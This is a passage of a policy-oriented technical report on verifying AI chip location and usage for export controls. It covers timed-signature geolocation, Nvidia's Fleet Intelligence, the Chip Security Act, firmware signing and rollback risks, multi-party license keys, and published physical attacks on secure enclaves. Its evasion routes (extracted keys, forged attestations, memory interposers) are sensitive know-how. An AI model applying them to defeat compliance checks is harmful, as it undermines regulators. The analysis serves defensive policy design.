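Vendors already try to keep the measured software small. In a design for running models on other people's servers, Nvidia places each package of programs in its own lightweight virtual machine with a minimal operating system and a dedicated start-up program. According to Nvidia's *Attestation*, the owner of a program can check everything in this "guest" TCB before releasing a secret, such as the key that decrypts a model. The job can't start without the key, so the server's operator has a reason to run the approved software. But a regulator usually has no such secret to withhold from a developer that trains its own model.

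### Finding a chip with a signature and a stopwatch

A location check might seem to need trusted software too, because an accelerator can't work out its own position. Satellite navigation is little help. Its signals are too weak to get through data center walls and are easy to fake, according to Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground*. Yet a verifier can get a reliable answer through software that it doesn't trust at all, because no signal travels faster than light. The check has five steps:

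1. A *landmark*, which is a server at a known place, sends the chip a new nonce and starts a timer.
2. The operator's network, host and driver pass the nonce to the chip.
3. The chip signs the nonce with its private key.
4. The operator's software passes the signed answer back, and the landmark stops the timer.
5. The landmark checks the signature and converts the time into a maximum distance.

If the round trip takes time t and the signal travels at speed v, the distance d obeys

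d ≤ v × t / 2

The division by 2 accounts for the signal traveling both ways. Light covers about 300,000 km per second in a vacuum, so a round trip of 1 millisecond puts the chip at most 150 km away. In optical fiber, light travels at about 200,000 km per second, so the limit is 100 km. A cautious verifier uses the vacuum speed, because a microwave link carries signals almost that fast. If the verifier assumed fiber, an operator with a microwave link could make a chip almost 150 km away appear to be within 100 km.

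Operator software, including a hostile driver, can add delay, which makes the chip look farther away than it is and can make a correctly located chip fail the check. But it can't remove delay to make a distant chip pass, because it can't sign the nonce itself or guess it in advance.

The chip also takes time to sign. Suppose the signals travel for 2 milliseconds and signing takes 8. A landmark that counts all 10 milliseconds as travel time can only place the chip within 1,500 km. Subtracting the 8 milliseconds lowers that limit to 300 km. But if the operator could run the chip faster and sign in 7 milliseconds, a chip up to 450 km away could pass as one within 300 km. A verifier that relies on the lower limit therefore has to trust that the chip can't sign faster than assumed.

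Export controls often need only a loose limit on a chip's location. *Location Verification for AI Chips*, from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), a think tank, separates proving where a chip is from the narrower problem of proving that it isn't in a restricted country. For a chip that is supposed to be in Malaysia, the landmark could be in Singapore. Hainan Island, in southern China, is almost 2,000 km from Singapore, so a chip there would take at least 13 milliseconds to respond. A faster response rules out Hainan and the Chinese mainland, even though the chip could be anywhere within 1,950 km of Singapore.

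A slow answer is inconclusive, since the chip may be far away or its reply may have taken an indirect route. The verifier can try again, use another landmark or send an inspector.

### What a location check still depends on

The **device key** has to stay in the chip. If an operator extracted it, a small computer in Malaysia could use it to answer location checks while the chip worked in China. The verifier also needs an accurate list that connects each key to a chip and its buyer. In *GPU Fingerprinting for Location Verification*, Tee and Happel propose recognizing each GPU by the peculiarities of its hardware instead of by a key. Their method re-identified up to 100% of GPUs in small-scale tests, but it isn't yet clear how well it would work across thousands of similar chips.

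The landmarks have to be where the verifier thinks they are. A server registered in Singapore but installed near Shenzhen would make smuggled chips near Shenzhen appear to be near Singapore. An intruder who controlled a landmark could make it report false response times. Requiring chips to answer two separately managed landmarks would make this harder. It could also expose a copied key, because a key used to answer from within 300 km of both Singapore and Tokyo must exist in two places.

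Each landmark's clock only measures an interval, so it doesn't need to show the right date, but an error of 1 millisecond shifts the distance limit by 150 km. The clock also has to be in the landmark itself, because if a program on the operator's server did the timing, the operator could report a shorter time.

Transformer reports an IAPS estimate that a worldwide system would need 100 to 500 new landmarks at about $25,000 a year each, or $2.5 million to $12.5 million a year in total. A demonstration with H100s used rented Google servers as landmarks instead. Renting is cheaper, but it puts the cloud company inside the trust boundary, and the verifier has to be sure which building its program is running in.

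Even a perfect check covers only the moment when the chip answers. Avellar (2026), in *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports*, points out that it reveals little about chips in transit or in a warehouse, because they aren't switched on. It also can't show who is using a chip, since a customer in China could rent one in Malaysia over the internet.

### Fleet Intelligence

Nvidia's Fleet Intelligence combines signed evidence with ordinary monitoring, so part of the product lies inside the trust boundary and part lies outside. Nvidia announced it as an optional service to help customers monitor their GPUs, and said in the same announcement that its GPUs contain no tracking hardware, kill switches or backdoors. On 30 November 2026, the company announced that it would require some AI cloud providers outside the US to use the tool. According to CBS News' *Nvidia expands chip export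 controls and tracking as Jensen Huang faces lawmakers*, this will let US Commerce Department audits establish which chips the providers have and where they are.

The operator installs an agent on each server. The agent collects signed measurements from the GPU and sends them to an Nvidia service. According to Nvidia, the service checks the measurements and returns a pass or a fail. The check runs daily or on demand and uses a nonce from Nvidia's servers.

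The agent also sends a stream of readings on power, temperature, utilization and errors. Nvidia's *Architecture* describes these readings passing from the GPU through the driver and two layers of monitoring software to the agent, and does not mention the chip signing them.

| Information | Where it comes from | What a dishonest operator could do |
|---|---|---|
| The GPU's authenticity and its firmware measurements | The GPU signs them, and Nvidia's service checks them | Withhold them |
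| Power, temperature, utilization and errors | The driver and monitoring software on the host | Change them or leave them out |
| Driver and operating system versions | The agent reads them from the host | Change them |
| Compute zone, the label for a machine's location | The operator enters it | Enter any label |
| Number of GPUs in the fleet | The operator enrolls each machine | Leave machines out |

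The agent's code is public, so a customer can check what it collects. A regulator can't tell from the published code what a particular server is running, because the operator could install a modified copy. If that happened, the regulator could still trust the signed measurements but not the other readings.

The settings also suit a tool for willing customers. According to Nvidia's *Configuration* page, an operator can turn the attestation off, change how often it runs, and exclude categories of data. Nvidia's *Usage* page describes a command that disconnects a machine from the service. These options wouldn't matter if Nvidia treated every missing attestation as a possible violation, but TechRadar's *Protecting US national security and advancing US technological leadership are core priorities* reports that the company hasn't disclosed its enforcement procedures or the penalties for failing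 to comply.

Many chips can't provide the signed part. Nvidia's *RPM Installation* states that attestation through the agent works only on Blackwell and newer GPUs, and only outside confidential mode. An H100 can run the agent, but it sends only the unsigned readings, even though the chip has a signing key and can attest in confidential mode. The tool covers more than 100,000 GPUs, but Nvidia hasn't published how many of them are new enough for attestation or have it switched on.

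Location is the biggest gap in the public record. In late 2025, an Nvidia official told reporters that the software could estimate a chip's position from delays in communication with Nvidia's servers, according to TRT World. Nvidia also confirmed to Reuters that the software could show which country a chip was in, Infobae reports. But the documentation for operators describes only the compute zone. In Nvidia's *Fleet Intelligence User Guide (v1.1)*, this was a group, such as a data center, state or country, to which the user assigned each machine. Since version 1.4.2 of the service, the agent has supplied the label, according to Nvidia's *Inventory*, but the operator still chooses it during installation.

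If Nvidia also times the signed answers, Fleet Intelligence could actually check location, because it already has the nonce and the signature. An auditor would need to know where the servers are, what signal speed Nvidia assumes and how it allows for signing time. If Nvidia relies on the compute zone, the location is only what the operator reports. Network addresses would be only slightly better evidence, since an operator can route its traffic through another country.

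The Commerce Department would also have to trust Nvidia, which sold the chips, runs the service that checks them and could suffer if an audit found them in China. The department could repeat the check itself if it had access to the signed measurements, not just Nvidia's pass-or-fail result. To find machines that an operator never enrolled, it would also have to compare the results with Nvidia's sales records. The site visits Nvidia has promised after delivery could help, because an inspector can count the chips in a rack without using the agent.

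### What the Chip Security Act would have regulators trust

The Chip Security Act, one of the candidates for inclusion in the annual defense bill, would legally require location checks and make exporters report chips that may have been diverted. The House Foreign Affairs Committee has approved it, according to the Washington Examiner opinion article *Pass the Chip Security Act*.

The bill leaves the choice of method open, so the trust boundary depends on which method is used. Infobae reports that the bill would accept site inspections, sworn statements by companies or signals from the chip. A regulator that relies on a sworn statement has to trust the operator. Inspections require it to trust the inspector, as well as the operator's honesty between visits. Signals require it to trust the device key and the landmarks.

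A marked-up draft published by the House Rules Committee would no longer require chips to be "outfitted with" location verification, only "secured by" it, which seems to leave more room for methods outside the chip. The draft asks for techniques that are "feasible and appropriate" when the law takes effect. A June 2026 amendment, also published by the committee, would have the Commerce Department consult hardware and software security experts and report to Congress within 210 days. Much of the boundary would therefore depend on decisions officials make after the law passes.

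Chip companies have objected to the bill on several grounds, two of which concern what someone would have to trust. The Center for Cybersecurity Policy and Law's *Congress' Proposed Chip Security Act Threatens to Create New Cyber Vulnerabilities* argues that location features would make the chips less secure. Whether that is true of the chip itself depends on the method. James Petrie told Transformer that, according to Nvidia's documentation, the necessary key is already in its processors, so a timed signature would add little. The regulator can leave an agent on the host outside its trust boundary, but the operator can't, because the agent has administrator rights and an intruder who took it over could seriously damage the server. Nvidia's decisions to publish the agent's code and limit it to reading data reduce this risk but don't remove it.

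The other objection is about scope. The ITI, a technology industry association, complains in DQ India's *The Unintended Consequence of the Chip Security Act* that a version of the bill raised the possibility of "workload verification methods". Its concern is privacy, but there is also a technical reason to separate workload checks from location checks. A location check can leave all the operator's software outside the boundary, while a workload check could bring millions of lines of it inside. An operator that accepted location checks might therefore reasonably refuse workload checks.

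Supporters reply that the bill requires less than its critics suggest. CAIS Action Fund's *The Chip Security Act* quotes a clause under which the bill may not be read as requiring a kill switch or *geofencing*, which disables a chip outside a permitted area.

In work that Infobae dates to September 2026, the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a research center at Georgetown University, compared ways to verify location. CSET found that timed signals and physical inspections were the two best methods and that signals were more cost-effective. It concluded that the most effective system would probably combine signals with a few inspections. Avellar also recommends combining methods, with a failed signal check leading to a video call or a visit. A video call is weaker evidence than a visit because an operator could stage the scene or generate false footage with AI.

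Signals and inspections work well together because they fail in different ways. An extracted key defeats the signal check at every distance, but an inspector can still find that the GPU is missing. Suppose a site has declared 2,000 chips, and small computers with copied keys answer for 100 of them. If inspectors tried to connect directly to 60 randomly chosen chips, they would have about a 95% chance of finding at least one missing.

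## Signing keys, firmware updates and verification services

Whoever signs firmware at the chip designer's offices can change how every chip counts its usage. Usage reports could therefore be false even if an inspector finds all 2,000 declared chips in their racks, each authenticating with its own key. This means the trusted computing base (TCB) includes people, computers and online services that may be thousands of kilometers from the data center.

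### Who holds which power

| Power | Usual holder | What misuse could do |
|---|---|---|
| Signing firmware | Chip designer | Make chips undercount or skip the license check |
| Issuing device certificates | Chip designer | Let a computer with no AI chip pass as a genuine one |
| Publishing reference measurements | Chip designer | Make altered firmware look approved, or approved firmware look altered |
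| Revoking certificates | Chip designer | Keep a stolen key in use, or make an honest operator's chips fail |
| Signing licenses | Authorizer | Let smuggled chips run, or stop lawful ones |

Nvidia holds the first four powers for the H100. According to Gu and colleagues, Nvidia's reference measurement files are signed and have their own certificate chain, so an operator can't substitute a false file, but Nvidia could publish one.

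The powers to sign firmware and to publish reference measurements are more dangerous in combination. Someone who stole the firmware key could sign a version that undercounts usage. The chip would run it, but the attestation report would contain an unfamiliar hash and the verifier would notice. If the thief could also publish reference measurements, the altered version would look approved. Giving the two powers to different organizations would therefore protect usage reports, but not a shutdown control, because a smuggled chip can start work without any verifier comparing hashes.

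A regulator can avoid depending on Nvidia's reference measurements by keeping its own list of firmware that its auditors have examined. Nvidia's revocation service is harder to replace, because a chip's designer is often the first to learn that a key has leaked. If the service doesn't respond, the verifier must either accept a certificate that Nvidia may have revoked or reject a chip that may be genuine. Under a treaty between two states, one would also be relying on a company based in the other.

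Ruiloba Portilla (2025), in *Hardware-Enabled Verifiability Standards in the Age of AI*, notes that secure boot needs no secret on the chip. The chip only has to stop anyone from overwriting the designer's public key. But an attacker who gets the designer's private key can change every chip that accepts firmware signed with it. Petrie (2024), in *Near-Term Enforcement of AI Chip Export Controls*, notes that an employee could do the same damage without stealing the key, by putting a back door into firmware that the company then signs.

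### Every signed release above the minimum

A signature on firmware stays valid after the designer finds a flaw in it. Rollback protection limits the damage by storing a minimum version number that can only rise. Suppose the designer has signed five releases:

| Release | Contents | Chip with a minimum of 11 | Chip with a minimum of 14 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | No license check | Rejects it | Rejects it |
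| 11 | Working license check | Accepts it | Rejects it |
| 12 | License check with a serious flaw | Accepts it | Rejects it |
| 13 | Test version with the check turned off | Accepts it | Rejects it |
| 14 | Corrected license check | Accepts it | Accepts it |

If the minimum is 11, the operator can install any of releases 11 to 14. All four are in the TCB, even if the chip has only run release 11 and the designer gave release 13 to just a few engineers. Future releases are in the TCB too, because they will also be above the minimum. Petrie warns that operators could exploit a single flawed release indefinitely on chips they last updated before it came out.

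The risk grows with the number of firmware releases a chip accepts. If each release has an independent 2% chance of containing a flaw that defeats the mechanism, a chip that accepts four releases has about an 8% chance of accepting at least one with such a flaw. For a chip that accepts 20, the chance is about 33%.

If an operator raises the minimum firmware version to release 14 and that release turns out to crash during long training runs, the operator can't go back to release 13. A designer may therefore want to test a release for weeks before making it the minimum, but chips can still run the older, flawed releases in the meantime. If the chip stores the minimum in eFuses, each increase could also use up one-time bits that a licensing scheme needs.

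### Nvidia's mining limiter

In 2021, Nvidia accidentally undid one of its own controls with a signed release. Miners of the cryptocurrency Ethereum were buying graphics cards that Nvidia wanted to sell to gamers. Wuebbling (2021) announced in *GeForce Is Made for Gaming, CMP Is Made to Mine* that the drivers for a new card, the RTX 3060, would detect Ethereum mining and cut its speed by about half. The company said in PC Gamer's *Nvidia says its cryptocurrency mining limiter 'cannot be hacked'* that a "secure handshake" between the driver, the chip and the card's firmware would stop users from removing the limit.

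The card went on sale on 25 February. In March, Nvidia released driver 470.05 to developers and members of a Windows testing program, and the driver let the card mine at full speed. A company spokesman admitted in TechRadar's *Did Nvidia just unlock RTX 3060 cryptomining by mistake?* that the driver "inadvertently included code used for internal development", which removed the limit in some configurations.

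Smith (2021), in *NVIDIA Fumbles, Releases GeForce RTX 3060 Driver Without Anti-Mining Throttle*, explains that the RTX 3060 accepted the unthrottled driver because it had a genuine Nvidia signature. Users therefore didn't have to break the handshake between the driver and the card. Nvidia withdrew the driver, but many people already had copies, and it had no expiry date. Some other checks for mining still worked, and the driver ran only on Windows, while industrial miners preferred Linux.

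Nvidia then required a newer driver, 466.27, for cards shipped from mid-May, according to its *Metro Exodus Enhanced Edition Game Ready Driver*. Cards already sold could still use the flawed driver. Smith (2021), in *NVIDIA Updates GeForce RTX 3060 Ethereum Throttle*, guesses that Nvidia blew an eFuse in each new card to block older firmware, and that the newer firmware then blocked older drivers. The new cards had no distinguishing label, so a regulator in the same position would need each chip to attest to the minimum firmware version it accepts.

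Driver 466.27 was newer than 470.05 despite its lower number, because Nvidia was developing several branches of its software at once. A chip that accepted any version from 466.27 upward would have accepted the flawed 470.05 driver. Rollback protection therefore needs a separate security number, which the designer raises whenever it wants to block earlier releases on every branch.

Petrie expects a license check to be simpler than the mining limiter because it doesn't have to distinguish between kinds of work. That might mean fewer flaws, but the limiter failed because Nvidia signed and released the wrong code, which could also happen with a license check.

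### Recovering from a flaw

Recovery takes four steps:

1. The designer corrects the flaw and signs a new release.
2. The operator installs it and raises the minimum version on each chip.
3. Each chip attests to the version it is running and to its minimum.
4. The verifier decides what to do with reports from the period when the chip could run the flawed release.

The attestation needs to include both the firmware release a chip is running and the minimum release it will accept, because a chip running release 14 with a minimum of 11 could go back to release 12 the next day. Petrie suggests adding the minimum to attestation reports that don't already include it.

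A firmware fix may have to pass through several companies. AMD's *Trusted Platform Module (TPM) Reference Code Errata* describes a flaw in shared code for TPMs, the security chips that sign many servers' measurements. An attacker with elevated privileges could exploit it to falsify attestation keys. AMD released corrected firmware to computer makers and told customers to get the update from them. A server's operator already has the privileges the attack requires and also decides when to install the update.

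Reports from before a firmware update are the hardest to deal with. Suppose the designer published release 12 on 1 February, and an operator raised a chip's minimum release to 14 on 1 July. The chip's metered total rose by 2,500 units in those five months, but a flaw in release 12 let the operator pause the meter. If the chip can do 1,000 units a month, it could have done up to 5,000, so as many as 2,500 units could be unrecorded. The period has to start when the flawed release came out, not when the designer discovered the flaw, because the operator might have found it first.

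The verifier could add the missing 2,500 units to the operator's total, but this would punish honest operators for the designer's mistake, while accepting the original total would reward dishonest ones. Electricity records might narrow the range. It would be better if the chip kept a permanent list of the releases it has run, in memory that the firmware can't erase. The verifier could then accept the reports of chips that had never run release 12.

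Recovery is harder if the flaw exposes a key. Updating an H100's firmware should give the chip a new attestation key, and the verifier can refuse the old one. But the device identity key is permanent. If it leaked, Nvidia would have to revoke the key's certificate, and the chip could no longer prove it was genuine.

### Chips that never update

Some operators will not install a firmware correction. A verifier can treat a chip that has an outdated minimum firmware version like one that fails to report. An authorizer has less leverage, because withholding licenses doesn't stop a chip whose old firmware can run without them.

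Petrie suggests a legal duty to update chips already sold. If that isn't possible, updating could be a condition of keeping the warranty or getting favorable treatment under export rules when buying more chips. These incentives may persuade a cloud company that wants next year's chips, but not a smuggler.

Firmware could also be designed so that each release expires after a limited number of clock cycles, and the operator has to install a newer one to keep using the chip. A flawed release would then eventually stop working, unless the flaw disabled the expiry check. But the designer would become an authorizer in practice, and its customers' chips would stop working if it went out of business or withheld updates.

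### Sharing control of the keys

Petrie suggests that each license could require signatures from several regulators, such as two thirds of those approved, to protect against the theft of one regulator's key. Suppose the exporting country, the importing country and an international agency each have a key, and a chip accepts a license with any two valid signatures. A thief would need to steal two keys to license any chips, but could then license every chip. If only the importing country's key is stolen, the other two parties can continue to issue licenses.

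The same rule determines when licensing deadlocks. If the exporting country refuses to sign during a trade dispute, the importing country and the agency can renew the licenses without it. But if the agency has also lost its key, the importing country can't get a second signature, and its chips stop working when their licenses run out.

If a chip requires k signatures from n parties, a thief needs k keys, and n − k + 1 parties can block a license. The last two columns below are based on an assumed 5% chance that each key is stolen in a given year and an assumed 5% chance that each party is unable or unwilling to sign when needed.

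| Signatures required | Keys a thief needs | Parties needed to block a license | Chance that a thief gets enough keys | Chance of deadlock |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 of 1 | 1 | 1 | 5% | 5% |
| 1 of 3 | 1 | 3 | 14.3% | 0.01% |
| 2 of 3 | 2 | 2 | 0.7% | 0.7% |
| 3 of 3 | 3 | 1 | 0.01% | 14.3% |
| 3 of 5 | 3 | 3 | 0.1% | 0.1% |

These figures also assume that thefts and refusals are independent, which may be unrealistic. If all the parties keep their keys in the same model of security device, one flaw could expose every key. If two of the three parties are close allies, they can issue or block licenses together, whatever the third wants.

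A deadlock over firmware leaves chips running the old version, including any flaws, whereas chips stop if a deadlock keeps them from getting new licenses. Petrie and Aarne suggest that different kinds of update could require approval from different parties. They would also allow updates to change the rules for approving later updates. If any two of three parties could change those rules, they could remove the third. Requiring all three to agree would prevent this, but if one party lost its key, the other two could never authorize a replacement.

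The chip itself has to check the signatures. If the parties sent their approvals to a server that signed licenses with a single key, whoever controlled the server could issue licenses without their approval. Dividing control of the license keys also does little good if one company can sign firmware alone, because new firmware can replace the regulators' public keys. The permanent start-up code should therefore require several signatures on the firmware too.

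The additional signers also have to know what they are approving. Each could compile the published source code and sign the firmware only if its hash matches that of their own build. This would reveal a back door that someone added during compilation, but not one that every reviewer missed in the source code. A second signer could have stopped driver 470.05, but probably only by testing its mining performance before signing.

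Petrie suggests using separate license keys for different batches of chips, and firmware keys could be divided the same way. With ten keys for 100,000 chips, one stolen key would affect 10,000 of them. However, this wouldn't help if the designer kept all ten keys in the same vault or signed the same flawed release with each.

A public log of releases would make it harder for a designer to give one customer a secret version. The designer would add the hash of each release to a list that nobody could edit unnoticed, and verifiers would reject any firmware whose hash wasn't on it. For a shutdown control, the chip's start-up code would have to require proof that the release was in the log. Even then, the log would show only that the designer had published the release, so a flawed release such as Nvidia's driver would still have qualified.

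### OpenTitan and Caliptra

Two open-source projects allow outsiders to examine the design of a root of trust. OpenTitan, maintained by the nonprofit lowRISC, has published the design, documentation and tests for a separate security chip. According to Google's *OpenTitan shipping in production* (2026), Nuvoton makes the first version, which is in Chromebooks now on sale. In March 2026, Google expected to deploy it in its data centers later that year. OpenTitan's July roadmap (2026) lists only Chromebooks as a current use and announces a second version with better protection against memory errors.

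Caliptra is a block of circuits that designers can build into larger chips, including GPUs. CHIPS Alliance's *Caliptra* (2025) lists a public specification and open-source code for the circuits and firmware. Anyone can contribute, but the founding companies (AMD, Google, Microsoft and Nvidia) decide major technical issues by a three-quarters vote that doesn't include regulators.

ASPEED, which makes server management chips, had Caliptra products by October 2026, according to PUFsecurity (2026), a company that sells key-storage circuits for them. Several memory manufacturers also use PUFsecurity's circuits in their security systems. Google lists Caliptra and OpenTitan among the projects it uses in its security hardware. None of these companies names an AI accelerator that contains Caliptra.

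A chip with an open-source core can still depend on proprietary circuits. EE World's *Side-channel protection meets open-source silicon trust* describes a Rambus product that adds a processor, protected memory and key storage to an unmodified Caliptra core. An auditor could read all of Caliptra's code without learning how these additions protect the keys.

Caliptra is also large, with more than 300,000 lines of hardware code by Caspia Technologies' (2026) count. GCOS III, the operating system that the 1972 Air Force panel thought far too big to analyze completely, had a similar number of instructions. Caspia reported 10 critical problems and more than 50 high-priority ones in Caliptra. It sells the tool that found them and has given details of only one type of problem, so these totals are weak evidence of how secure Caliptra is. But Caspia could examine the code without a chip designer's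 permission.

Both projects include *ownership transfer*, which could defeat a governance mechanism by letting a new owner take control of firmware approval. Google presents it as a way to move away from co-signing so that owners can control their own update schedules, and Microsoft lists it among Caliptra 2.1's features. It is useful to a company that wants to protect its own servers, but a company under inspection could use it to approve firmware with a false meter. A governance scheme would have to disable ownership transfer or require several parties to approve it.

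Publishing the source code for a chip's design doesn't prove that a particular chip matches it. Design software converts the code into a layout, and a foundry turns the layout into silicon, so someone could add or change a circuit at either stage. An auditor can compile open-source firmware and compare its hash with the chip's attestation. There is no equivalent check for the circuits, because any measurement the chip reported would come from the same hardware that the auditor is trying to verify.

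Fraunhofer AISEC's *Laboratory Security Evaluation of the OpenTitan Silicon Root of Trust* describes tests on production chips, carried out with Google and lowRISC. The researchers exposed the silicon, looked for signals that could reveal keys, and used lasers to try to cause errors. They published their testing tools so that others could repeat the work. The tests were designed to measure how well the chips resist attacks. The researchers don't report comparing the circuits with the published design, which would require imaging the manufactured chips.

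## Physical tampering and independent testing

The researchers who exposed OpenTitan's silicon and aimed lasers at it worked with the chip's developers and published their work. An operator could secretly run similar experiments on its own AI chips.

### What possession gives the operator

An operator can tamper with its own chips more easily than a thief can steal data from a cloud server, because the thief has to get into the building, work quickly and leave no trace. The operator has years, privacy and thousands of identical chips, so it can ruin some while learning how to alter the rest. If 2% of an operator's 10,000 chips fail in a normal year, a regulator would expect about 200 dead chips, and another 50 ruined in experiments might not stand out. Requiring the operator to hand over every failed chip would make these experiments riskier.

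The tools are also getting cheaper. O'Gara and colleagues cite scanning electron microscopes, which can image a chip's circuits, and focused ion beams, which can add or remove material on a finished chip. Chip factories need such equipment to find manufacturing faults, so nobody can keep it off the market. Shrinking circuits and extra layers of wiring make it harder for an attacker to find the right part of a chip and for an inspector to find what an attacker has changed.

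Time helps an attacker less if chips soon become obsolete. O'Gara and colleagues assume that an accelerator has a working life of about three years. If the designer fixes known weaknesses in each new generation, an attacker has to start again each time.

### The first chip and every chip after it

The cost of altering n chips is roughly

total cost = F + n × m

where F is the cost of working out the attack and m is the cost of repeating it on each chip. Suppose F is $5 million. If each chip then takes $50,000 of laboratory work, altering 10,000 chips costs $505 million. If each takes $2,000, the total is $25 million. For a limit on total computation, m matters far more than F, but it is also the harder number to find. Petrie and Aarne think that states can probably defeat the best current enclosures, but they find the cost per device difficult to estimate.

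Some attacks don't have to be repeated. An attack's reach depends on what the attacker obtains and which reports the verifier accepts.

| What the attacker obtains | What it can falsify |
|---|---|
| Control of the meter in one chip | That chip's reports |
| One chip's signing key, if the verifier ties each key to a registered chip | That chip's reports, from any computer |
| One chip's signing key, if the verifier accepts any genuine chip | Reports for any number of machines |
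| A secret that all the chips share | Everything that relies on the secret |
| Knowledge of a firmware flaw, learned by opening one chip | Reports from every chip with that firmware, perhaps by software alone |

When many machines share a secret, compromising one machine can expose the data on all of them. Secret Network, a blockchain service, kept one master key inside Intel's SGX enclaves on many people's servers. Chuang, Seto and colleagues (2026) report in *TEE.fail* that they extracted a key from a single server and used it to get the master key, which protected the whole network's confidential data.

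### Attacks on server processors in 2025 and 2026

That result was one of several against the enclaves and confidential virtual machines that some governance proposals rely on. In the autumn of 2025, academic teams announced three physical attacks, WireTap, Battering RAM and TEE.fail, each of which used a device attached to the server's memory. WireTap and Battering RAM worked on servers with the older DDR4 memory, and TEE.fail extended WireTap to the newer DDR5.

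| Attack | What it broke | Access | Cost of equipment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Battering RAM | Protected data and attestation keys in Intel's SGX | Physical access to the server's memory | Under €50 |
| TEE.fail | Attestation keys for SGX and Intel's confidential virtual machines; signing keys inside AMD's confidential virtual machines | Physical access to the memory and control of the operating system | Under $1,000 |
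| Software attack on AMD's EPYC Milan | The secret from which the processor derives its attestation keys | Software only | No special hardware |

The figure for Battering RAM comes from KU Leuven, whose researchers developed it with the University of Birmingham. Chuang and colleagues compare their budget with an earlier estimate of about $170,000 for such equipment. They bought theirs secondhand and think a hobbyist could do the same. Goodin (2025), in *New physical attacks are quickly diluting secure enclave defenses*, reports that the attack takes three minutes, that one version of the equipment fits in a briefcase, and that the attacker doesn't need to reconnect it afterwards.

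TEE.fail extracted Intel keys from fully updated machines that Intel's attestation rated as trustworthy, so Intel couldn't attribute the result to poor maintenance. Vendors often dispute results on those grounds. When a researcher claimed in 2024 to have extracted a root key for SGX, Intel (2024) replied that the test systems lacked the latest fixes and weren't properly configured.

In the software attack, from May 2026, researchers extracted the root secret of an older AMD server processor without touching the hardware (*Insecure Despite Proven Updated*, 2026). An operator that could do this on one server could presumably repeat it on every similar server at almost no extra cost.

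### How the vendors responded

Intel and AMD regard the memory attacks as outside what their products promise to prevent. Intel said it didn't plan to list WireTap or Battering RAM in the public catalog of security flaws, and that customers should understand how well the machines they rely on are physically protected. It also said that an optional mode on some newer processors gives more protection against attacks like Battering RAM. *TEE.fail* (2025) reports that Intel has kept the same position, and *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025) reports that AMD planned no fix. Nvidia told Goodin that physical controls, in addition to protections such as Intel's, reduce the risk to GPUs.

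The TEE.fail and Battering RAM attacks would be difficult to fix. *TEE Anchor* (2026) traces both to the way server processors encrypt memory. The same data in the same place always produces the same encrypted result, so an observer can recognize when data repeats. Early versions of SGX used a stronger method, but they protected only a few hundred megabytes, and the method would slow down a server with a terabyte of memory. The encryption circuits are fixed in the silicon, and Intel has indicated that a microcode update can't change them.

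AMD has sometimes released fixes for attacks it considered out of scope. Its bulletin *SEV Firmware Arbitrary Code Execution* describes one such attack, which required physical access and could let an intruder run code on the processor's security controller. AMD released firmware fixes for it in December 2025.

Schneier on Security's *New Attacks Against Secure Enclaves* (2025) objects that enclaves are supposed to guard against physical access. Goodin found that vendors' marketing encouraged this belief. Nvidia, for example, had claimed protection against "anyone with physical access to the servers." A regulator should therefore rely on a vendor's published threat model and ignore its advertising.

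### What this means for GPU attestation

A customer using a confidential GPU relies on attestations from both the host processor and the GPU. Chuang and colleagues got past both without extracting a key from any GPU. They forged the processor's attestation with a stolen Intel key and paired it with a genuine report from a GPU in a different computer. The report was not tied to the virtual machine that was supposed to be using the GPU, so the customer's checks succeeded even though the work ran without protection.

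This seriously undermines any scheme that runs monitoring software in a confidential virtual machine on the operator's own server. The operator could remove the software, run whatever it liked and still send the auditor a valid attestation. One stolen key is enough if the auditor accepts any genuine Intel processor, but if the auditor keeps a list of approved processors, the operator has to attack each one. At an hour per server, including installation, attacking 12,500 servers with eight GPUs each would take about six technicians working for a year.

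A usage total that the GPU signs with its own key is less exposed to the three attacks, because they read or altered the server's main memory, which a meter inside the GPU doesn't use. An attacker also couldn't substitute another GPU's report if the regulator addressed each request to a particular registered chip. But this doesn't show that the GPU itself would withstand a physical attack. Nvidia doesn't promise protection against sophisticated physical attacks on the GPU, and designs built on the GPU have the same limitation. *PAL*M* (2026), a scheme for attesting to the properties of AI models, assumes that the H100's hardware is trustworthy and excludes physical attacks from its scope, including swapping one GPU for another.

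Chuang and colleagues recommend accepting only processors known to be in physically secure places. *TEE Anchor* notes that tightly guarded data centers resist these attacks better. This is sensible advice for a bank that rents servers from a large cloud company, but it doesn't help a regulator when the guards work for the company under inspection. In that case, the protection has to come with the chip or from inspectors the regulator trusts.

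### Three ways to protect the hardware

A *tamper-evident* seal leaves a mark that an inspector can find if someone opens the device, but it doesn't stop them from opening it. Petrie and Aarne suggest adapting the seals and round-the-clock cameras used to monitor nuclear materials. Such seals are simple and need no battery. Experts can apparently defeat some older ones, but it would be difficult to do this unnoticed on a large share of a data center's accelerators.

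A *tamper-responsive* enclosure has sensors that detect an intrusion and trigger a reaction. One design runs a fine conductive mesh through the walls and measures its electrical properties, which change if someone drills through it. Other sensors watch for lasers, radiation, unusual voltages or rapid temperature changes. The enclosure may react by erasing keys or permanently damaging the chip, for example with a voltage surge. The sensors have to keep working when the power is off, including during shipping, so the enclosure needs a battery.

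The remaining option is to derive a key from the enclosure itself, using what engineers call a *physically unclonable function*, or PUF:

1. When the device starts, a circuit measures small manufacturing variations in the enclosure's mesh.
2. It converts the measurements into a secret key.
3. The key decrypts something the device needs, such as its signing key.
4. If someone has cut the mesh, the measurements change, the circuit produces the wrong key and the decryption fails.

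Deriving the key from the enclosure works without a battery, because a drilled enclosure will give the wrong key the next time the device starts. But calculating the key may take seconds, which is too slow to stop an attack on a running device. O'Gara and colleagues describe a design that switches to continuous monitoring after start-up and deletes the key if it detects an intrusion.

| Protection | Effect of tampering | Where it fits | Main weakness |
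|---|---|---|---|
| Seal and inspection | A mark that inspectors can find | Usage reports | Inspectors need access, and an expert may be able to repair the seal |
| Tamper-responsive enclosure | Erased keys or a disabled chip | Usage reports and shutdown controls | Needs constant power, and a false alarm can destroy a working chip |
| Key derived from the enclosure | The device can't recover its key | Usage reports; shutdown controls only if the chip can't work without the key | Slow to react unless combined with sensors |

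### Why a shutdown control needs more than a seal

If an inspector finds a broken seal on a chip that reports usage, the regulator can reject the chip's past reports and treat the operator as a violator. An enclosure that only erased the signing key when opened would also be enough to reveal tampering, because the chip could no longer sign reports and the regulator would notice that they were missing.

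Neither would enforce a shutdown on an operator that no longer cares about inspectors, because a chip without a signing key can still do arithmetic. To enforce one, the enclosure has to remove something the chip can't run without.

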